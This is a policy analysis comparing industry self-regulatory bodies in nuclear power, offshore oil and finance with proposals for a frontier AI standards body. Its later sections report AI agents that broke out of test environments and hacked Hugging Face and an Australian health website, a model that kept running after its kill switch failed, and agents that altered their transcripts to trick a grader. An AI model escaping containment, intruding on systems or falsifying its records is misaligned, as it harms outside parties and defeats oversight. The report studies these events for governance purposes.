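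- **Technology.** Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs. Rigs move between sites with different geology, and companies drill in different ways.
- **Trade secrets.** Michael Bromwich, who then led the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections might reveal technical information that companies did not want to share with one another.
- **Antitrust law.** Oil executives wanted assurance that nobody would use their cooperation on safety as evidence of illegal collusion. Regulated utilities worry less about this, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out.
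- **Fragmentation.** The industry includes global oil companies, small independent producers and specialist contractors, so its members have less in common than nuclear utilities do.

The commission objected most strongly to housing the new institute within the American Petroleum Institute (API), the obvious host, and considered it essential to keep the two separate. API was the industry's main lobbyist, and it also wrote safety standards that the Department of the Interior adopted as federal regulations. One industry representative told the commission that these standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore operator to adopt a full safety management system.

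API set up the Center for Offshore Safety. Six years after the spill, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* was still calling for an independent organisation with no advocacy role. The Academies suggested making the Center independent of API and requiring every organisation that works offshore to join (WorkBoat, *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*). The Center's director replied that he would love everyone to be a member, and that non-members could already use its technology and practices (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). As the Center entered its second decade, API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS* still called it "API's Center for Offshore Safety".

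There is little evidence on whether the Center has made drilling safer. Its two main indicators of serious incidents rose for several years and then fell in 2021. The National Academies committee that examined them in 2023 thought injuries to individual workers had driven these changes, which would make them a poor guide to the risk of another blowout. The committee judged that the industry had become better at managing the risk of catastrophe since 2010, but it listed many possible causes, of which the Center was only one. The government had also created a new safety regulator and made safety management systems compulsory, and API had updated more than 250 standards and recommended practices.

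The same committee found little evidence that companies were working together to improve safety culture across the industry. According to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*, the committee considered the Center an effective place to do this, but not every company took part.

Membership has grown, but many important companies are still not members. In 2023 the National Academies put members' share of offshore operations at more than 60 per cent, and the Center put it at 78 per cent for 2024. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy, which checked the 2024 figure against federal data, found only two drilling contractors among the members. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the 11 people who died there, is not a member.

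These gaps distort the Center's statistics. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy counted twelve workers killed in occupational accidents in American offshore operations between 2020 and 2024, and the Center's reports included three of them. At least six of the other nine died at facilities run by non-members. The blog credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety management and sharing lessons, so its complaint is mainly about who takes part and how much they report.

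The largest oil companies were willing to pay for some kinds of collective safety. In July 2010, four of the five biggest committed $1 billion to the Marine Well Containment Company, which would keep equipment ready to cap a blown-out well. Smaller companies could buy access without joining, although many independents worried about the cost and preferred a cheaper rival. Selling access avoids much of the free-rider problem because the owners can charge anyone who wants to use the equipment.

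The oil industry also lacked an insurer like NEIL. Federal law then capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million in most cases, not counting the cost of removing the oil. A few of the largest companies could cover a major accident themselves, and others feared they could not afford the premiums if Congress raised the cap. When the commission reported, mutual insurance for offshore drilling was still a proposal.

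### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan already had a body like INPO when the Fukushima accident happened. The industry founded the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI) in 2005, three years after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, admitted falsifying inspection records. JANTI sent teams to review plants and circulated lessons from incidents. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

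Japanese utilities met at least two of the six conditions. They were regional monopolies that hardly competed, and an accident at one hurt all the others. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was out of service.

JANTI was weak because it had little means of making a utility act. It lacked INPO's hold over chief executives, and the government did not make up for this. The nuclear safety regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an investigation commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the companies had captured their regulators.

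Even a stronger body might have missed the tsunami danger. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, but put off building defences against one. Reviewers who mainly watch how staff run a plant could easily overlook the height of its sea wall.

In November 2012, the industry replaced JANTI with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which copied more of INPO's methods. Utilities' chief executives promised to act on JANSI's recommendations, and it began to rate plants and share the results with them. This let JANSI put pressure on the people who could order changes.

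It is hard to judge whether JANSI has worked, because most Japanese reactors stood idle for years after the accident. Japan also created a more independent regulator two months before JANSI opened, so any improvement could be due to either. The regulator took the most visible action against a large utility when it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 until the end of 2023 because of security failures there.

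### Regulators that watch and regulators that step back

American electric utilities offer a comparison between strong and weak industry bodies with similar members. When political opposition blocked government rules on toxic coal ash, utilities relied on a voluntary plan from an industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority also runs nuclear plants and belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

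Oversight was weaker for ash than for reactors at the same utility, so differences between companies cannot explain the gap. The cause may be that ash had no regulator, or that an ash accident did less harm to other utilities, since a burst ash dam did not threaten to close all their coal plants.

The commission gives a second example from finance. In 2004 the SEC began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The commission chose both examples as warnings, so they don't show how often voluntary arrangements fail when the government withdraws.

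The commission's comparison of offshore deaths is more systematic. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture, but some of it may instead arise because many small operators work in the Gulf.

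Short and Toffel (2010) provide the most direct test of regulatory pressure in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined when these commitments improved compliance rather than remaining symbolic.

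Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspections make a neglected promise easier to discover, whereas a manager who promises something to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

Facilities with a poor record of compliance were also significantly less likely to follow through. This is a problem for any industry body because its worst members are the most likely to cause an accident that hurts everyone. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

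Their results may reflect self-selection. Managers who volunteered without a threat may already have been more conscientious, so the threat itself may not be why the others did worse. The facilities also made their promise to a government agency, not to an industry body that could put its own pressure on them. Still, the finding on inspections agrees with van Koten's laboratory experiments.

### Is the list fitted to the cases?

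With only three organisations to compare, it is easy to find six conditions that seem to explain their differences. A different author might have chosen the age of the industry or the quality of each body's first leader.

The additional cases reduce this problem but don't remove it. Offshore oil comes closest to a real prediction, because the commission published its doubts before the Center for Offshore Safety had any record. It warned that a fragmented industry would find it harder to create an institute, and that one controlled by API would lack credibility. Participation was still incomplete more than a decade later, which fits the warning. But there is no good evidence that companies stayed out because they feared antitrust suits or the loss of trade secrets, and they may simply not have joined because they didn't have to.

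A government backstop is the condition with the widest support. Japan lacked a strong one, the EPA withdrew from coal ash, and Short and Toffel found that inspections made firms' promises more reliable. The offshore case shows that a backstop also has to reach the firms that create the danger. The American offshore regulator has direct authority over the companies that operate wells but not over their contractors, who do about 80 per cent of the work, according to the National Academies.

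There is good but narrower evidence that industry bodies are stronger when members have more to lose by leaving. Offshore companies can ignore the Center without losing their insurance or their right to drill, and many do. The commission had already pointed out that the government could change this by making membership a condition of access to offshore oil, much as Congress did for stockbroking.

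The effect of severe penalties is harder to separate from the effect of how hard it is to leave. A penalty does little to deter a member that can resign to avoid it, so the two conditions tend to appear together. None of these cases combines severe penalties with an easy exit, so they don't show whether penalties matter by themselves.

Shared harm and a lack of competition do not seem to be enough to make an industry body strong, since Japan's utilities had both and JANTI was still weak. Shared harm could still be necessary for a strong voluntary body, but FINRA, which is compulsory, operates without much of it. FINRA's members also face real penalties even though they compete on the thing it oversees.

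The additional cases do little to show whether measurement makes industry bodies stronger. The Center's data are poor partly because companies can choose whether to join and report, so poor measurement may be a result of a body's weakness as well as a cause of it.

The offshore case also suggests that separation from the industry's lobby belongs on the list of conditions. Responsible Care and the Center both belong to trade associations that argue against regulation, while INPO and FINRA do not. Separation alone is not enough, because JANTI was separate from the Japanese utilities' trade federation but still had little power over the utilities.

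## What has the AI industry built or proposed so far?

Frontier AI developers have one working industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance and supports research but does not inspect or punish its members. In 2026 company leaders and outsiders proposed stronger arrangements, several modelled on FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of that kind without government oversight, but no reliable report shows that it has opened. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that no regulator can enforce.

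### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. CNN (2023) described it as one of the voluntary safeguards that developers were adopting ahead of an expected push by American and European lawmakers for binding rules. Canada's chemical producers had likewise adopted Responsible Care while their government was reviewing its law on contaminants. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, according to its list of announcements, and its *Membership* page still lists only these six companies.

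To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a six-person board with one person from each member. Four of the six work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. None is a chief executive, whereas most of INPO's board members are chief executives who can order changes at their own plants.

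The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, enough to cover about ten days of INPO's spending. In 2025, 61 per cent of the Forum's spending went on programmes and 35 per cent on administration. It calls itself "industry-supported" but does not publish what each company pays. If the six members shared the whole $3 million equally, each would pay $500,000, about a tenth of the average INPO member's share.

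Much of the Forum's work is writing guidance. It has published papers on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for extra safeguards. Another paper proposes which test results companies should make public, share only with trusted experts, or keep to themselves. The Forum has also published a technical report on third-party assessment, though the Forum does not assess its members itself.

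The Forum also helps pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund created in late 2023. The four founding companies and philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn provided the money. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that developers and regulators can use to measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that had run it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing.

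The work that most resembles INPO's is an agreement to share information, which the member companies signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats from people trying to steal a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or in making weapons

INPO also sends teams to check whether plants have acted on such warnings. The Forum has no inspectors, and its annual report describes no penalty for a member that ignores a warning or doesn't share one.

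The Forum resembles a standards body with a research fund. It does not check whether companies follow its guidance, so it is not a self-regulatory body in the sense used for INPO, Responsible Care and FINRA. Even Responsible Care in its early years made members report on their own progress.

### Proposals for a stronger body

In April 2026 Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a proposal for an AI self-regulatory organization that the government would supervise, much as the SEC supervises FINRA. Google published its own framework in June.

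OpenAI wanted the government to do more of the oversight itself. On 2 June it published a blueprint for federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines. In the blueprint, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop the states from setting their own rules. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that works with developers on testing their models.

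The White House had issued an executive order on frontier AI the day before. The order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

OpenAI also backed the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether an AI system meets international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes these specifications as a shared technical language that would let institutions in one country trust assessments made in another. Appia would do for AI roughly what ISO did for environmental management and, like ISO, would leave enforcement to others.

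Developers have since gone furthest with an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In an essay on 14 July, he called for the United States to create an organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and submission would later become compulsory.

Hassabis thought the organisation would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to hire leading technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). A body like that could not run on the Forum's $3 million a year. Three days after his essay, news outlets reported a plan for an industry body that had the Treasury's backing.

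Two company leaders made further proposals in September, after AI agents at several developers had broken out of their test environments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers give outside evaluators permanent access to verify their safety measures. He also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on common safety standards. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. INPO similarly borrows evaluators from other utilities, but makes the final judgement itself.

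Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, resisted the request for an exemption. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Offshore oil companies had also wanted assurances about antitrust law before they would cooperate on safety.

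### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

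Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to follow-up reports described in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. It was still unclear how the body would enforce its standards.

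The companies originally wanted federal oversight but changed course when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without government oversight, the body would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and SEC supervision, so its formal powers would be closer to INPO's.

OpenAI confirmed in a statement that the three companies are working together on a standards body. Reports of its name, its timetable and the decision to do without oversight come from The Information's anonymous sources, and Stan notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the story. On 13 September, before the plan had a name, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

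As of the end of November 2026, the authority is best treated as a plan. On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published essays on how to restrain AI development. Bloomberg's account of them, in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, does not mention a new industry body. This is only weak evidence that the launch is still some way off, because the essays were mainly about legislation and limits on AI itself.

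### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The Accord is a single page, and in it each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it makes sure that models do not break into computer systems.
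2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer resembles the certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005 and has a similar weakness. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but the Accord does not say how strict the controls must be. A company could therefore pass with modest controls that worked as it planned.

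Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies also do not have to use the same auditor or tests. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about equally safe companies, and outsiders would have no simple way to compare the results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might narrow these differences.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring, described the approach as "self-policing". The Accord names no penalty and sets up no organisation to collect fees, hire inspectors or hear complaints. However, its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate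 federal policy. It is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

All of the six signatories except Nvidia and xAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are involved in the Forum, the Accord and the planned Standards Authority.

### How the arrangements differ

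The arrangements differ most in who checks a developer's work and when.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Never | None |
| Executive order of June | The federal government | Before release | Examines models that developers volunteer |
| Hassabis's proposal | A new testing organisation | Up to 30 days before release | Sets up the organisation; submission later compulsory |
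| Standards Authority (planned) | Apparently auditors that it certifies | Before release | None |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | During training and deployment | Signed it but cannot enforce it |
| Amodei's evaluators | Outsiders with permanent access | At all times | None at first; he now wants a law |

The timing matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent an accident during training. The Accord covers training but relies mainly on the company's own staff to notice a problem as it happens. Amodei's evaluators would have much the same access as employees, so they might notice it too.

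An advantage of pre-release testing is that every developer can face the same test at the same stage. An evaluator who works inside one company learns a great deal about it but may have little basis for comparing it with others. INPO combines the two approaches by evaluating every plant and tracking each plant's data between visits.

Hassabis's proposal is the most explicit about funding and would have the industry pay for most of the work. The Accord leaves each company to arrange its own audits, so presumably each would pay its own auditor. That avoids free riding on a shared budget, but an auditor who gives an unwelcome verdict risks losing the client. A body that certified auditors, as the Standards Authority reportedly would, could help offset this pressure by withdrawing certification from those who were too lenient.

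### Audits required by law

Some states have gone further than the voluntary arrangements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. From 2028, Illinois will require developers covered by its law to undergo an independent audit of their compliance every year, whether or not they have signed the Accord or joined an industry body.

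Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. According to Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before deployment, and would create ways to shut down a dangerous system. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have made a law of this kind more likely.

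Developers have begun asking for compulsory rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in each company. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Amodei also wants the government to be able to halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily, which no private body could do to a company that refused to join it. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones.

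## Could frontier AI developers sustain such a body?

Frontier AI developers could easily afford a body as large as FINRA, but a voluntary one would probably be weak. A large member could leave and still operate, and the body would then lose much of its budget. A federal law could make membership compulsory, but it would expose the body to the constitutional challenges that FINRA faces.

The table applies the six conditions drawn from the older industry bodies to AI.

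| Condition | Frontier AI at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts all | Through new regulation, but not visibly through lost sales |
| Members do not compete on what the body oversees | No, they compete on the models themselves |
| Results can be measured | Incidents partly, dangerous capabilities poorly |
| The body can impose a real penalty | Not yet |
| Leaving is costly | No |
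| Government backstop | Strong powers, but no agency supervises a body |

### Do rivals suffer when one developer's agents break out?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit weaknesses in software. Its AI agents began communicating through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and code, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts. The agents also got into an Australian government health website.

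Rivals shared some of the political consequences. On 10 November Australia's government published the recommendations from its review of the health website incident. The same day, it announced plans for binding rules on every frontier developer operating in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties.

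The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so that incident cannot be its only cause.

There is little sign that customers punished anyone for the break-in. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, while The Business Times had reported more than $40 billion in mid-August. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if OpenAI's sales grew at all after the break-in, it is hard to argue that OpenAI's rivals lost much business because of it.

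Some companies may even gain from such incidents. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event in October expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits for companies that build AI defence and security systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

Frontier developers are more like chemical companies after Bhopal than like nuclear utilities. They have reason to fear what governments will do after a rival's accident, but no accident has yet threatened to shut them all down, the way Fukushima shut down Japan's reactors. A worse accident could change this quickly. Barnett and King's method of tracking rivals' share prices could test how much one developer's accident hurts the others, although Google's and Microsoft's share prices also reflect their many other businesses.

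### Competing on the models under test

Unlike nuclear utilities, frontier developers would have to hand over to the body the product they compete on, often before its release. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has called their rivalry "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

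At that pace, the 30-day review that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed could be expensive. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10 per cent, and the developer takes in $70 billion a year. A month's delay would cost it about $580 million, not counting customers lost to rivals. The cost would be lower if the review overlapped with the developer's own testing, or if every rival had to wait too. Developers willing to wait therefore have a reason to prefer a compulsory review to a voluntary one.

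Competition might also help enforcement. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026), Thomas argues that developers would want the body to scrutinise their rivals. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one should gain when the body enforces it. This could produce plenty of enforcement, but a developer gains most from the rule that costs its rivals the most, which may not be the rule that prevents the most accidents.

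INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would be hard to copy, because an AI engineer who examined a rival's unreleased model could bring trade secrets back to their employer. Thomas would therefore have permanent staff run the tests, and have engineers on loan serve only on the committees that draft rules.

The body would also have access to unreleased models from every frontier developer. That would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its test results could be national security secrets, which FINRA's examination results have never been.

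### What a test can measure

AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, whereas engineers agree on how to count a reactor's emergency shutdowns, even if that count is an imperfect guide to safety. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that standard tests stop being informative once models score near the top, and that evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are. A certificate also describes a model only as it was when it was tested, and the system may keep changing.

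A model may interfere with its own test, too. According to The American Conservative, OpenAI's agents altered the transcripts of their actions in July to trick the automated grader. An AI body would need to protect its measurements from the models it was testing, a problem INPO does not have with reactors.

Incidents should be easier to count than capabilities, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for reporting them. A record of confirmed break-ins could then do for AI what the record of shutdowns does for nuclear power. But that record would depend on developers reporting incidents honestly and promptly, and Australia's government called the disclosure of the health website incident inadequate.

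The body would also need to decide which developers it covers. Thomas suggests starting with any organisation that has a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market reach. The threshold measures the computing used in training rather than what the model can do, so he would eventually replace it with a test of capability.

### Penalties and the cost of leaving

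The planners of the Standards Authority have not settled how it would enforce its standards. It could refuse to certify a lenient auditor, but this would hurt a developer only if customers or governments cared about the certificate. Hassabis expects developers to want the tests for the prestige, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Prestige is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, but a weak one for a market leader that people already take seriously.

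Federal agencies could make certification more valuable by buying AI only from developers that comply with approved standards. Thomas points out that the president could do this without waiting for Congress.

Anthropic's history shows how easily a developer can abandon a voluntary commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No regulator, insurer or industry body could hold it to the original promise.

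One interpretation is that developers abandon safety commitments when keeping them would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A more favourable one is that Anthropic might have kept a promise that also bound its rivals, which fits Amodei's request in September for common standards. Even then, members of a voluntary body would be tempted to abandon their commitments whenever a company outside it moved ahead.

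Frontier developers also have no equivalent of NEIL, the mutual insurer that makes it costly for a utility to leave INPO. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep its customers, its computers and its right to release models.

A mutual insurer for AI would give developers a strong reason to inspect one another. If three developers shared losses equally, each would pay a third of the damage the other two caused. But three companies are too few to spread a very large loss, and insurers have little experience from which to price the risk.

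### Who could afford it, and who could walk away

FINRA plans to spend about $1.4 billion on operations and projects in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). With OpenAI's reported $70 billion, the total is about $135 billion, so a body of FINRA's size would cost the two companies about 1 per cent of their combined annualised revenue.

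Neither revenue figure is audited, and both come from unnamed sources. They are also run rates, which scale up a recent period to a full year, so actual revenue for the year could be different. But even if actual revenue were half the reported total, the body would cost only about 2 per cent of it.

The body might not need FINRA's budget. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a staff the size of INPO's, about 375 people, would cost $375 million a year, excluding computing power. That is 0.3 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue, about the same share that FINRA collects from its members in fees. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is already paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would be $200 million a year, nearly twice INPO's annual budget.

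The body's dependence on each payer would be a bigger problem than its cost. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone funded a $1.4 billion budget in proportion to their reported revenue, OpenAI would owe about $726 million and Anthropic about $674 million. Either company could remove about half the budget by leaving.

| Who pays | Largest payer's share | Budget left if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, by reported revenue | 52% | $674 million of $1,400 million |
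| Three developers, equally | 33% | $933 million of $1,400 million |
| Six developers, equally | 17% | $1,167 million of $1,400 million |
| INPO's 22 members, if they paid equally | 4.5% | $105 million of $110 million |
| FINRA, with one firm earning $30 billion | 1.3% | $1,602 million of $1,623 million |

If OpenAI paid half of the body's budget, it would have influence even without any votes, because the staff would know that many of them could lose their jobs over a verdict it disliked.

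If the body held a full year's budget in reserve, as FINRA aims to do, it could replace OpenAI's contribution for almost two years. Members could also agree to keep paying for several years after giving notice of withdrawal.

Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would then also cover the use of foreign and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run) on American computers, and each developer would have less financial leverage over the body. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models, so some of the same companies would still pay much of the bill. The levy would also need a law.

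The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral funders pay for the most sensitive work, writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. It compares developers that pay their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Separating the funding would protect the writing of standards, but the people running the tests could still depend on a few large payers.

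Firms that can afford to fund such a body still face a free-rider problem. Suppose three firms in the earlier example each receive a third of the benefit. A firm gains 300 if it joins the other two, 400 if it stays out and they continue, and 100 if its refusal makes them quit and it pays for oversight alone. Each firm therefore has reason to join only if the others would stop funding oversight without it.

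### Would the government stand behind it?

When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, according to Thomas. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Restrictions on one developer can therefore spread to another, but the episode produced neither a standing rule for developers to follow nor an agency to supervise an industry body.

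The administration seems to want companies to act first. A draft order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 (Li Jia), gives this account, summarizing anonymously sourced reporting by The Information.

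David Robinson, who recently left a leading job on OpenAI's safety team, called the voluntary White House Accord "no substitute for hard law", the Los Angeles Times reports. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called big technology companies' attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

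Supporters of self-regulation also rely on the threat of government action. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says companies govern themselves partly to avoid government intervention, and that doing it well reduces the threat of outside regulation. That threat gives developers a reason to build a good body, but perhaps not to keep it strict once the threat has faded.

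Thomas would make the threat permanent by turning part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, into a supervising agency. The agency could ask the industry body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Van Koten's experiments support this kind of government check.

However, the supervisor might not stay strict for long. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the industry body's board to protect it from political pressure. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

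Independent governors would hold a majority on this board, but each new independent would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. Thomas thinks this rule would produce governors whom the industry respects. The rule would also let developers block a candidate they expected to be tough, which FINRA's member firms cannot do by themselves.

### Do developers need an antitrust waiver?

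American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and an agreement between developers to delay new models would do that even if its purpose were safety. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Amodei wants a narrow waiver, but OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't think his company needed one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would let companies slow development together.

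Sharing warnings is legally much safer than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same reasoning could cover weaknesses in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. It applies less well to release dates, spending on training or the speed of development, because companies compete on these.

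Courts judge many joint projects by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Safety does not fit easily into that test. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that safety benefits can legally offset a loss of competition.

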